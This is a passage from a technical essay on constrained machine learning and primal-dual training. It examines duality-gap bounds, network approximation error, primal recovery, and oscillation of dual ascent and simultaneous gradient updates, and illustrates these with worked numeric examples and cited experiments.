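The next step contains a slip. Occupancy measures are shares that add up to 1, so one has to divide by 1 − γ to turn a difference in occupancy into a difference in value. The paper's own formula for the value includes this division, but the proof of the theorem leaves it out. With the missing factor restored, the bound becomes

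D_net ≥ P* − (B₀ + ΛB_r) ε/(1 − γ)²

and Λ now belongs to a problem whose limits are higher by B_r ε/(1 − γ)².

A small example confirms that the printed bound is false. At each time step, a robot on a ledge earns a reward of 1 and can either stay or step off. If it steps off, it earns nothing more. The ideal policy always stays, but the available policies must give every action a probability of at least 0.5%. This class is ε-universal with ε = 0.01. The example also includes a constraint that every policy satisfies with slack, so its multiplier is zero.

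| Discount factor γ | Value of the ideal policy | Loss of the best available policy | Printed limit on the loss | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.74 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 33.1 | 1 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, an error of half a percentage point in each action probability reduces the robot's reward by a third. The corrected limit still holds but is uninformative in this case, because it equals the ideal policy's entire value. A sharper proof could not remove the second factor of 1/(1 − γ), since for very small ε the loss in this example is about γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

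Later papers have kept the printed form of the bound. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), a companion paper from the same group, repeats both the bound and the mistake. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) also uses the version with a single factor. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) instead multiplies the approximation error by an unspecified, problem-dependent constant, which could include the missing factor.

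The corrected bound is demanding. If γ is 0.99 and all rewards are at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100. With Λ equal to 1, guaranteeing a dual value within 10 of P* then requires ε ≤ 0.0005. The proof also requires that some policy can meet limits 5 units higher than the real ones. Λ may depend on the horizon, because *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* caps the multiplier at 2/((1 − γ)ξ). For a fixed margin ξ, this adds a third factor of 1/(1 − γ). That factor cancels if the margin is a fixed share of the largest possible value, which also grows like 1/(1 − γ).

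The requirement is even stricter when several agents act together. According to *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), the error of the joint policy is at most the sum of the individual errors, so ten agents with an error of 0.01 each could have a joint error of up to 0.1.

The definition of ε-universal also requires the network to be within ε of the ideal policy in every state. Suppose a policy always turns left on one side of a line and always turns right on the other. A network whose action probabilities vary continuously must pass through 50% somewhere, so near the line its distance from the ideal policy is at least 1, however large the network is. However, the proof's inequality for x only requires the policies to be within ε on average over the states that the ideal policy visits. A continuous network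 whose probabilities change steeply near the line can achieve that if the ideal policy spends little time there.

### The two-bridge experiment

Paternain and colleagues tested their theory in a gridworld, a simulated map of square cells. The agent starts on the left and has to reach a goal on the right by crossing one of two bridges. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step elsewhere. The shortest route uses a bridge marked unsafe, and the safe bridge requires a detour. The constraint requires the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability.

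The policy was a lookup table with separate probabilities for moving up, down, left and right in each cell. The training algorithm alternated between searching for the policy that maximized the Lagrangian at the current multiplier and updating the multiplier. It raised the multiplier if that policy violated the constraint and lowered it if the policy satisfied the constraint with a margin.

The experiment compared two ways of doing the first operation. One used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the exact maximum, and the duality gap effectively vanished. The other took a single policy-gradient step, which slightly adjusts the probabilities to increase the Lagrangian. The gap then fell more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it will end up near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases.

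In the second part of the experiment, Paternain and colleagues grouped neighbouring cells and made all cells in a group share the same action probabilities. Coarser groups correspond to a larger ε. The gap increased as the groups became coarser, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. The robot that could not tell two doors apart had the same problem.

These results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence about neural networks. A full lookup table can approximate any stochastic policy on the grid arbitrarily well, so the vanishing gap confirms strong duality for the ideal class. The grouped tables have limited capacity, but the paper does not calculate ε for them. The experiment shows that the gap grows with coarseness, but it does not test whether the gap grows in proportion to ε or how it depends on the horizon.

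### How large a network does a given ν require?

Chamon and colleagues define ν as a distance that works for every function in the ideal class. Taken literally, this rules out small values of ν whenever the proof relies on splicing. For a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, a decomposable class that contains the constant functions 0 and 1 also contains functions that alternate between them on arbitrarily thin stripes. A network of fixed size with standard units can change direction only a limited number of times along any line. If the stripes are thin enough, its output is nearly the same on most neighbouring stripes, so its errors on each such pair add up to about 1. Its average error is therefore about 0.5, and ν cannot be smaller than that, whatever the network's size.

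The four-step derivation above avoids this difficulty because it uses the approximation only once, for the solution of the tightened problem. It therefore requires only that some network be close to that one function. Whether a network of reasonable size can be that close depends on how complicated the solution is, which nobody knows in advance.

Two calculations show how much this matters. The first concerns all functions on the cube [0,1]^d with slope at most 1, where d is the number of inputs. We can build such functions by dividing the cube into N^d smaller cubes and placing a pyramid-shaped bump on each one, pointing up or down, with height at most 1/(2N). If a network has fewer than N^d parameters and they depend continuously on the target function, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that two exactly opposite functions of this kind, g and −g, have the same parameters and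 that each has at least one bump of full height. The network gives the same output for both, so its error is at least 1/(2N) for one of them. Keeping the error below ν at every input therefore requires at least (1/(2ν))^d parameters.

The second calculation uses Barron's theorem. If C is the first moment of the target's Fourier transform (scaled to the size of the input region), a network with K hidden units can achieve a root-mean-square error of at most 2C/√K. With C = 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 40,000 units, each with d + 2 parameters. Root-mean-square error is close to what the supervised bound needs, since the average error is never larger.

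| Inputs d | Needed for every function with slope at most 1 | Sufficient for one function with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 310 million | 280,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁷ | 480,000 |
| 100 | 10¹⁷⁰ | 4.1 million |

Both columns are for ν = 0.01. A scan of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs, so the network in Barron's theorem would have about 2.6 billion parameters, which is large but feasible. However, the number of units is proportional to C², and C can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. C is infinite for a function that jumps, and constrained problems can easily have such solutions, since splices usually jump. Barron's theorem can then apply only to a smoothed version of the solution, and a steeper version has a larger C.

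Papers that apply the theory tend to rely on ν shrinking as networks grow. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) argues that this happens because a wider network can contain several smaller ones and combine their outputs. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) says that a larger network can make the representation error arbitrarily small, so it describes its own duality gap as approximately zero. Neither argument gives a value of ν for a particular network, which a bus company would need in order to know how far its schedule might be from the optimum.

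No one seems to have published a measurement of ν for a practical network. Measuring it would require knowing the ideal solution, which would leave little need for the theorem. Chamon and colleagues list ν among the quantities that are often hard to estimate. Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021), in *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, say the same about their own version of the bound and describe the theorem as mainly a statement that suitable values exist. In practice, they recommend enlarging the network and the dataset until the performance is good enough.

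Zhang and his co-authors come close to measuring this in one experiment. They trained networks to predict how a simple object moves under friction that varies with its position, and they constrained the prediction error near the point where a controller had to stop the object. They added noise of known size, which fixed the optimal value at 0.04. Each network had two hidden layers, ranging from two units and one unit up to 16 and 8. For every network size, they trained on 15 random datasets at each of five sample sizes, from 100 to 15,000. As the networks and the samples grew, the final value of the Lagrangian appeared to converge to 0.04.

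This experiment measures the combined effect of all three errors, so it cannot isolate ν. With few samples, the larger networks overfitted and reached values near zero, which is below the true optimum. The smallest network had a median of 0.21 with 10,000 samples, too high to fit on the chart, but its median was back within the chart's range with 15,000. Approximation error does not depend on the number of samples, so much of that 0.21 probably came from training runs that went wrong. The problem also had only three inputs (position, velocity and control), so it provides little evidence about how ν behaves with thousands.

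### Policies that output only a mean and a variance

For agents with continuous actions, the main obstacle may be the form of the policy's output distribution rather than the network's size. A policy network usually outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and sometimes also its variance, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. A larger network can compute the mean and variance more accurately in each state, but the distribution is still a single bell curve. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that the parametrizations in the literature "are not necessarily universal approximators of distributions".

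Suppose a drone flying towards a tower must choose how far to shift sideways. The tower blocks shifts between −1 and 1 metres, and the permitted corridor ends at −3 and 3. Because of noise, the drone must pass on each side equally often. The ideal policy shifts by −2 or 2 metres with equal probability and never hits anything. A narrow Gaussian centred on 2 is just as safe but always passes on the same side. To use both sides equally from the same starting point, a Gaussian has to be centred on 0, directly in front of the tower. Even with the best standard deviation, about 1.9 metres, only 48% of flights then pass safely. About 40% hit the tower, and the rest leave the corridor.

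A single Gaussian can match at most about half of a distribution with two narrow, well-separated peaks. The theorem's distance ε is therefore about 1, however many parameters the network has. With ε = 1, the corrected bound allows a loss larger than any value the agent could earn. A policy that outputs a mixture of two Gaussians would avoid this particular problem. So would a finite list of actions, because the network could then output a separate probability for each action, as the lookup table did in the gridworld.

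In continuous spaces, though, an agent may not need to randomize. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* relies on an earlier result that deterministic policies can attain every combination of values that stochastic policies can, provided that no single state has positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. A narrow Gaussian could therefore send the drone to each side equally often if its mean alternated between −2 and 2 across thin strips of starting positions. But a continuous mean has to pass through 0 between strips, so the drone would still hit the tower from a few starting positions. Making those positions rarer requires a steeper function, so the outcome again depends on network size.

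Many tasks do not require a policy that can pass an obstacle on both sides, and a Gaussian policy can work well in them even though the theorem does not cover it. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, an agent used a Gaussian policy with fixed variance to cross a square area with five obstacles. It had to avoid each obstacle with a probability of 99.9%. Averaged over 500 test runs at each checkpoint, safety reached this level for all five obstacles after about 10,000 training iterations, and the final policy was safer than required. Passing each obstacle on one side was enough, so the policy did not need a distribution with two peaks.

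## Does a correct optimal value come with a safe model?

The bounds for finite networks apply only to the optimal value. A hospital could know that the lowest permissible error rate is about 10% and still not have a classifier that achieves it. Getting from a solved dual problem to a feasible, near-optimal model is called primal recovery. Chamon and colleagues call the difficulty of this step a fundamental limitation of duality in general.

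### Dual ascent on two models

The usual training method, dual ascent, alternates between training a model at the current multipliers and updating the multipliers, as in the two-bridge experiment. The multipliers start at zero and cannot fall below it. Each update adds η times a constraint's violation to that constraint's multiplier, where η is a step size. The violation is negative if the model meets the limit with room to spare.

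In the earlier class, model A has loss 0 and risk 1, model B has loss 1 and risk 0, and the limit on risk is 0.5. With η = 0.6, the multiplier moves by 0.3 each round.

| Round | λ | Model trained | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 1 | no |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | 1 | no |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | 1 | no |
| 4 | 0.9 | A | 1 | no |
| 5 | 1.2 | B | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 0.9 | A | 1 | no |
| 7 | 1.2 | B | 0 | yes |

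The run then alternates between A and B forever, so stopping after 100 rounds gives the unsafe A as the last iterate, and stopping after 101 gives B. A smaller η keeps λ closer to its optimal value of 1, but the run still switches between the two models.

At λ = 1, both models have a Lagrangian of 0.5. A's total is a loss of 0 plus a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the limit, so we can't tell from the total whether a model is safe.

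The same failure occurs without a duality gap. Suppose the class also contains every splice of A and B, which closes the gap and makes P* = D* = 0.5. A splice that uses A on a share s of the inputs has loss 1 − s and risk s, so its Lagrangian is 1 − s + λ(s − 0.5). At λ = 1 this equals 0.5 for every s, and at any other λ the only minimizer is pure A or pure B. Dual ascent therefore produces the same table as before, and training never returns the optimal splice, s = 0.5, even though the class now contains it.

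On feasibility, the main theorem of Chamon and colleagues guarantees that, with high probability, at least one minimizer of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers exceeds no limit by more than the sampling error ζ. In the two-model class that minimizer is B, but a training run could just as well return A. For the output of dual ascent, a second theorem bounds only the distance between the final Lagrangian value and P*, which is at most ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ). The paper notes that this bound does not guarantee that the final model is near-optimal or even approximately feasible.

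With several constraints, there may not even be a feasible minimizer. With one constraint there always is, because if every minimizer broke the limit, raising λ would raise the dual value, and λ would not be optimal. But suppose there are two limits and three models:

| Model | Loss | Violation of limit 1 | Violation of limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | −3 | −3 |

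The Lagrangian is λ₁ − λ₂ for X and λ₂ − λ₁ for Y, so the dual value cannot exceed 0. Setting both multipliers to zero attains this bound, but the only minimizers are then X and Y, and each violates a constraint. Convex losses that meet all the theorem's assumptions can produce this example, so the printed claim is too strong when there is more than one constraint.

### Drawing a model at random

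Individual iterates may be unsafe, but their average violation shrinks. Each round adds at least η times the violation to the multiplier λ, so after T rounds the average violation is at most λ/(ηT). Slater's condition keeps λ bounded, so this upper bound falls towards zero as T grows. In the two-model run, λ is 1.2 after 100 rounds, which gives a bound of 1.2/(0.6 × 100) = 0.02. The run has produced A 52 times and B 48 times by then, so the average risk is 0.52, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 by exactly 0.02.

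The classical fix is to save the model from every training iteration and pick one at random for each prediction. Chamon and colleagues prove that the expected value of each constraint then exceeds its limit by at most ζ plus a term that shrinks like 1/(ηT). The expected loss exceeds P* by at most ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe the same idea as a game. One player chooses a classifier to make the Lagrangian small, and the other chooses multipliers to make it large. Their choices may never settle, but the averages approach an equilibrium. The result holds for any class of classifiers, however limited, because every expected loss is linear in the probabilities with which the classifiers are drawn.

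The algorithm can require a lot of training. For demographic parity with two groups, the paper bounds the number of rounds by 16B² ln 5/ε², where B is a cap on the sum of the multipliers and ε is the accuracy to which the players reach equilibrium. With B = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 26 million rounds, each of which trains a classifier. Even then, the result may violate the parity constraint by about 0.10 because the multipliers are capped. The algorithm may stop much sooner, since it measures its own error in every round.

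A more serious drawback for safety is that the guarantee covers only the average over draws. In the hospital example, one draw in five used the classifier that was less accurate for the minority group, which gave that group an error rate of exactly 8%. If a supplier instead made one draw per hospital, the group's error rate would be 12% at a fifth of hospitals for as long as they used that classifier.

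The models X and Y are a more extreme case. Dual ascent alternates between them and never trains Z if the multipliers start at zero and η is below 2. A model drawn at random from an even number of rounds meets both limits exactly on average, but X and Y each break one of the limits.

Storage is also a problem. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, notes that keeping all the intermediate models is less feasible when they are very large. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) reduce the number by solving a linear program after training. It finds the probabilities that give the saved models the lowest average loss while keeping the average constraints within their limits. An optimal solution needs at most m + 1 models for m constraints, so the hospital would need to store only two. They still consider randomized models unappealing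 in practice, because they take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and can make a decision feel less fair.

Cotter and colleagues also tested on seven datasets whether the randomness is necessary. They compared random mixtures with the last iterate and with a "best" iterate, chosen by ranking the saved models on training loss and largest violation. On COMPAS, the error and the violations oscillated during training. On test data, the last iterate did strictly worse than the best one for four datasets and similarly for the other three. The best iterate often did as well as a mixture.

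Choosing the best iterate is therefore a sensible default, but it has no guarantee in general. With X and Y, no iterate is feasible. As an alternative, Agarwal and colleagues propose training a classifier for each point on a grid of multipliers and keeping the single one with the best trade-off. On training data, this grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities that the randomized classifier achieved, though test results were very close. Grid search also becomes impractical as the number of constraints grows. For a protected attribute with four values, the grid would need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which compares the groups separately for each true label.

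### When is a single model nearly safe?

Elenter and colleagues set out to explain why deploying the last iterate works fairly well in many experiments. They trained a classifier to predict reoffending on COMPAS while remaining almost insensitive to gender and race. Each constraint requires that changing only one of these attributes in a person's record change the prediction by at most 0.001 on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The model was a two-layer network with 64 sigmoid units, trained for 400 iterations.

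Training accuracy settled about halfway through. From then on, each constraint but one was violated in 30–45% of iterations. Because the violations did not all coincide, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of iterations. For comparison, four constraints each violated independently 38% of the time would all hold in only 15% of iterations. Stopping at an arbitrary point would therefore usually give an infeasible model.

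Their theorem limits how large such violations can be. It compares the ideal solution with any network that minimizes the Lagrangian at the network class's optimal multipliers, so it does not matter which minimizer training happens to return. The largest difference between their constraint values is at most

M [1 + (Mβ/(σμ₀)) (1 + Δ)] √(2mMν(1 + Λ)/μ₀)

Here Λ is the sum of the network class's optimal multipliers, and Δ is the larger of Λ and the corresponding sum for the ideal class. Since the ideal solution is feasible, the expression also limits the violation. The other constants come from the assumptions:

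- The main loss is strongly convex in the model's outputs. Moving the outputs a distance d away from the minimum raises the loss by at least μ₀d²/2.
- The constraints are convex in the outputs, and the slopes of all the losses change at most β times as fast as the outputs.
- The constraint Jacobian, which collects the constraints' slopes at the ideal solution, has full rank. This means that no weighted combination of those slopes cancels out, and σ measures how far they are from cancelling.

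The theorem also assumes a stronger form of Slater's condition, which requires some function in the ideal class to satisfy every constraint strictly and to have lower constraint values than the Lagrangian minimizers.

The square root comes from strong convexity. At fixed multipliers, some network is within ν of the ideal minimizer, so the best network's Lagrangian is at most (1 + Λ)Mν above the ideal minimum. A network at distance d from the ideal minimizer has a Lagrangian at least μ₀d²/2 above that minimum. Hence d is at most √(2(1 + Λ)Mν/μ₀) for every network that minimizes the Lagrangian. Several networks may still minimize it, but they must all be close to the same function. The full-rank condition is needed to limit how much the network's optimal multipliers differ from the ideal ones.

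A small example shows both the effect of strong convexity and the drawback of the square root. Suppose a model gives the same output φ, between 0 and 1, for every input. Its loss is (1 − φ)², its risk is φ, and the risk limit is again 0.5. The Lagrangian's minimizer, φ = 1 − λ/2, changes gradually with λ. Dual ascent with η = 0.6 now converges to the optimum, φ = 0.5, and the violation shrinks by 30% each round.

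Now suppose the available models can only output 0.5 ± ν, 0.5 ± 3ν and so on. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the outputs 0.5 − ν and 0.5 + ν tie, and the second breaks the limit by ν. In this example M, β and μ₀ are all 2, while σ and the multipliers are 1, so the theorem's bound is 20√ν. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.1 requires ν ≤ 0.000025, and at most 0.01 requires ν ≤ 0.00000025. Making the guaranteed limit on the violation 10 times smaller requires ν to be 100 times smaller, which takes 10,000 times as many hidden units at Barron's rate.

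The true violation in this example is only ν, so the bound is very pessimistic. The Lagrangian is flat at its minimum here, so an output error of ν raises it by ν², while the proof allows for an increase proportional to ν.

The assumptions also exclude many safety requirements. Error rates and rates of positive predictions are not convex, so the theorem does not cover the hospital's 8% limit. Redundant constraints, such as demographic parity for every group in a population, make σ zero. In the COMPAS experiment, σ is probably small and the bound large, because Kullback–Leibler divergence is nearly flat close to zero and the limit is only 0.001.

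For a training run, Elenter and colleagues prove a similar bound for the iterate whose multipliers give the highest dual value. This bound adds the optimization error ρ and a term proportional to η under the square root. That iterate may not be the last. Barthakur and Chamon make the same point about their algorithm for equality constraints, since dual ascent does not improve steadily from round to round.

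Elenter and colleagues then compared the last iterate with a predictor that draws an iterate at random for each prediction. The two had similar accuracy and constraint violations. Both were less sensitive to gender and race than an unconstrained model, which was slightly more accurate.

They also found that the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the model's capacity increased. However, they reduced capacity by projecting the input data into fewer dimensions with a fixed random linear map, not by narrowing the network. This projection removes information that no network could recover. If it includes gender and race, it also mixes them with the other features, which makes them harder to ignore. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that richer models oscillate less, but it does not show how much a wider network would help. It also cannot test the square root, because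 ν was not measured.

Other experiments are also encouraging. Barthakur and Chamon replaced each full minimization with a single gradient step and still obtained feasible models that performed well, without an extra recovery step. *Learning Samples Importance* reports near-zero violations of constraints on individual inputs, with almost no change in test accuracy.

### Adding a squared penalty

*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds αv² to the usual term λv for a constraint violated by v. The second weight, α, grows during training. In the two-model class with λ = 0, model A has a value of 0.25α and model B has a value of 1. Once α exceeds 4, B is the only minimizer, and the dual value equals the correct P* of 1. If the class also contains the splices, setting λ = 1 makes the optimal splice the only minimizer for any positive α, because the squared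 term breaks the tie.

Boero and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the augmented problem has no duality gap even for a finite network. Their bound on the loss has no term in ν, so the class is fully PACC learnable, with ε₀ = 0. They also prove that the iterates become feasible on the training sample without averaging if the dual values converge and the error of each training run shrinks to zero.

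The result on learnability requires finite optimal weights, whose conditions are harder to meet. The losses and the network must be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks. The Lagrangian must also curve upwards in every direction of weight space that leaves the active constraints unchanged. Large networks usually have redundant weights that can change without affecting the output, so the Lagrangian is flat in those directions.

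On a COMPAS task like that of Elenter and colleagues, the augmented method reduced the oscillations. Its last iterate was slightly more accurate than the ordinary method's and satisfied the constraints better. The share of predictions that changed when gender was flipped fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. Randomizing over the ordinary method's iterates worked about as well as using the augmented method's last iterate. This differs somewhat from the earlier finding that the ordinary method's last iterate is about as good as a random draw, so the safety of the last iterate may depend on the details of training.

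### Giving the policy access to the multipliers

In reinforcement learning, ties can be so extensive that the optimal multipliers cannot be used to identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, connected by a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

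One optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability, which gives each place a third of the robot's time. A fixed weighting of the rewards pays 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂:

- If both multipliers are below 1, the robot does best by returning to the base as often as possible, which is half of the time. That leaves too little time for at least one region.
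- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the robot does best by staying in that region forever.
- If both equal 1, every step pays the same, so every policy is optimal.

The duality gap is zero, so the dual problem gives the correct value of 1/3. But no weighting singles out a policy that meets the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect the problem to be widespread. An unconstrained task always has an optimal policy that does not randomize, while many constrained tasks have only randomized solutions. In those tasks, therefore, some policies that maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers do not solve the constrained problem.

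They solve this by treating the multipliers as part of the state. During training, the policy receives the robot's position and many different values of the multipliers, and it learns to maximize the weighted reward for each. After deployment, the multipliers keep changing. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, measures how far each reward fell short of its requirement, and raises or lowers the multipliers accordingly. The multipliers therefore record past shortfalls. If the robot has neglected R₁, λ₁ rises until the policy switches to staying there.

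If the trained policy maximizes the Lagrangian for every value of the multipliers, the long-run average of each constrained reward meets its requirement with probability one, and the expected main reward is below the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. These guarantees apply to the whole trajectory, and the policy at any one moment may be far from feasible. In the monitoring example, none of the ten-step stretches shown gave R₁ exactly a third of the time, but the average over all of them did.

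Ordinary primal-dual training, which updates the policy and the multipliers together, also switches between policies in this example, but it has to relearn the right behaviour after each switch. In the run the paper shows, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but the policy did not change until about 390,000. The augmented policy switched at once because it had already learned what to do for each value of λ₁. Averaging the saved policies is another option, but it again requires storing them all. The agent would also have to follow each policy it draws for a long stretch, because averaging action probabilities state by state can change the result, as it did for the robot with two doors.

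Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method in a 10 × 10 square with four regions. The agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the four regions, respectively. It met every requirement in all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps.

State augmentation suits requirements like these, where a shortfall now can be made up later. The agent must also be able to measure its constrained rewards after deployment. The hospital could use state augmentation only if it kept learning the true diagnoses of its minority patients, and later good results would not undo the harm from earlier bad ones.

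## Can training find the network that the theorem relies on?

The guarantees so far assume that training returns a network close to the best one for the current multipliers. State augmentation assumes this for every value of the multipliers. But the Lagrangian is not convex in a neural network's weights, so gradient descent can settle on a poor solution. The objective also changes whenever the multipliers change.

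### The oracle assumption

Chamon and colleagues write the assumption into their algorithm as one of its steps. In each round, the algorithm must obtain weights θ that satisfy

L̂(θ, λ) ≤ min L̂(θ′, λ) + ρ

where L̂ is the Lagrangian measured on the training sample and the minimum is over all possible weights θ′. Theorists call such a procedure an oracle, because the proof uses its output and does not depend on how it works. Paternain and colleagues make the same assumption for reinforcement learning. For every λ ≥ 0, their learning algorithm must get within a fixed distance of the largest possible Lagrangian.

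The assumption is very demanding if it must hold with the same ρ for every λ. When λ is large, the constraint dominates the Lagrangian, so an error of ρ in the total allows an error of only about ρ/λ in the constraint. The algorithm would therefore have to find the safest possible policy almost exactly. However, the proof needs the assumption only for the multipliers that occur during the run.

With an oracle, the rest of the argument is short. Suppose training at λ returns a model f that violates the constraint by s. At another multiplier λ′, the Lagrangian of f differs by (λ′ − λ)s. The smallest Lagrangian at λ′ cannot exceed that of f, so

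g(λ′) ≤ g(λ) + ρ + (λ′ − λ)s

If the dual value g(λ′) is more than ρ above g(λ), the last term must be positive, so s has the same sign as λ′ − λ. Dual ascent adds ηs to the multiplier, which moves it towards λ′. An imperfect oracle therefore still gives the right direction until the dual value is within about ρ of its optimum.

The theorem also requires many training runs. Chamon and colleagues set the number of rounds at about U/(2ηMν), where U is the squared size of the optimal multipliers, and they limit the step size η to 2ζ/(mB²). Suppose there is only one constraint, and that the optimal multiplier, M and B all equal 1, ν is 0.01 and ζ is 0.05. Then η can be at most 0.1, and at that step size the theorem requires 501 rounds, each of which trains a network to within ρ of the minimum.

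A large ρ can make the iterates much worse even though the theorem still applies. In the class with models A (loss 0, risk 1) and B (loss 1, risk 0), exact training at η = 0.6 ended up alternating between A and B every round. Suppose instead that training gets stuck and switches models only if doing so lowers the Lagrangian by more than 0.8, which makes it an oracle with ρ = 0.8. The run then stays with the unsafe A for seven rounds while λ climbs from 0 to 1.8, stays with B for seven rounds while λ falls from 2.1 to 0.3, and repeats this cycle. At λ = 1.8, the run's Lagrangian is 0.9, although the true dual value there is 0.1 and the dual optimum is 0.5. If training never left A, λ would rise forever and no finite ρ would describe the oracle.

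### How far does the evidence for the oracle reach?

Chamon and colleagues cite experiments and theory suggesting that stochastic gradient descent finds good local minima for deep networks. They add that training with fixed multipliers is an ordinary unconstrained problem, like training with a penalty.

The best evidence of this kind concerns very large networks. When a network has far more weights than training examples, gradient descent can often bring the training loss close to zero. The loss cannot be negative, so a value near zero must be close to the global minimum.

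A Lagrangian usually lacks such a check. If the constraint conflicts with the main loss, the Lagrangian's minimum is unknown, and a flat training curve doesn't show whether a better network exists. The reported value may then be too high, as in the run stuck on model A. The dual value is supposed to be a lower bound on P*, but this is not guaranteed if training misses the minimum.

The evidence is weaker in reinforcement learning. Paternain and colleagues argue that policy-gradient and actor-critic methods perform well because they get close to the largest possible reward. But a policy can perform well and still be far from the maximum, which is unknown for most tasks. The agent also collects its own data, so a poor policy may never visit the states it would need to learn from to improve.

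Hardly anyone trains to convergence before each multiplier update, because it would take too much computation. The usual shortcut is to alternate between updating the weights and updating the multipliers. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees no longer hold with this shortcut, though they report good results when the two updates run at different speeds. Paternain and colleagues note that earlier proofs for such methods assume the policy learns so much faster than the multipliers that the multipliers are effectively constant. Training with two fixed learning rates only approximates this condition.

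### When simultaneous updates spiral outward

Alternating between weights and multipliers can fail even if the Lagrangian is simple and has no bad local minima. The class that contains every splice of A and B is an example. A splice that uses A on a share s of the inputs has the Lagrangian 1 − s + λ(s − 0.5), and the optimum is at s = 0.5 and λ = 1. Writing u = s − 0.5 and v = λ − 1 for the distances from the optimum turns this into

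L = 0.5 + uv

Suppose s is the model's only weight. A gradient step of size α lowers L in u and raises it in v at the same time:

u ← u − αv,  v ← v + αu

The squared distance from the optimum, u² + v², grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step, so the pair (u, v) spirals outward around the optimum. With α = 0.1 and a starting point of s = 0.6 and λ = 1, one turn takes about 63 steps.

| Step | Multiplier λ | Risk s (limit 0.5) |
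|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 63 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 126 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 189 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 252 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 315 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In every row the multiplier is within 0.01 of its optimal value, yet the model becomes steadily less safe. At step 343, s falls below 0, which is impossible for a share. Clipping s to the range from 0 to 1 stops the growth but not the circling.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the general form of this example. For L = xᵀAy, where x and y are vectors and A is an invertible matrix with singular values σᵢ, each step multiplies the error by a matrix with eigenvalues 1 ± iασᵢ. Their magnitude, √(1 + α²σᵢ²), exceeds 1 for every positive step size α. A smaller α only slows the growth. In the two-variable example, the distance grows by about 37% per turn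 with α = 0.1 and by 3% with α = 0.01.

Updating s first and then using its new value to update λ stops the outward drift, but the pair still circles at a roughly constant distance. Averaging the iterates gives a much better result than taking the last one. Over the first 63 steps of the simultaneous run, which make up one turn, the average risk is 0.500, while the risk at the end of the turn is 0.64.

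Curvature can remove the problem. The model with loss (1 − φ)² and risk φ has the Lagrangian 0.25 + u² + uv, where u = φ − 0.5. The extra u² term pulls the model back towards the optimum, and with α = 0.1 the error eventually shrinks by about 10% per step. Li and colleagues note that the standard guarantee of fast convergence for simultaneous updates requires curvature in both variables, but a Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers and so has no curvature in them. Curvature in the model variable is enough in this example, but a general guarantee would need further conditions on how the constraints depend on the model.

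One can also create the missing curvature by changing the multiplier update. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Integral control tends to overshoot, because the sum stays high for a while after the violation has ended. A proportional–integral controller adds K times the current violation, so the model trains against λ + K(s − 0.5). In the spiralling example, the first update becomes

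u ← u − α(v + Ku)

With K = 2 and α = 0.1, the risk after 63 steps is 0.499 instead of 0.64. This update is the same as adding a squared penalty with a weight of 1, so it acts like Boero and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian. A third term can respond to how quickly the violation is rising. Li and colleagues' optimistic method for language models instead damps the rotation by predicting the next gradient.

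These remedies stabilize the interaction between weights and multipliers, but they do not help a network leave a poor local minimum, so the oracle assumption is still needed.

### How hard is the problem in the worst case?

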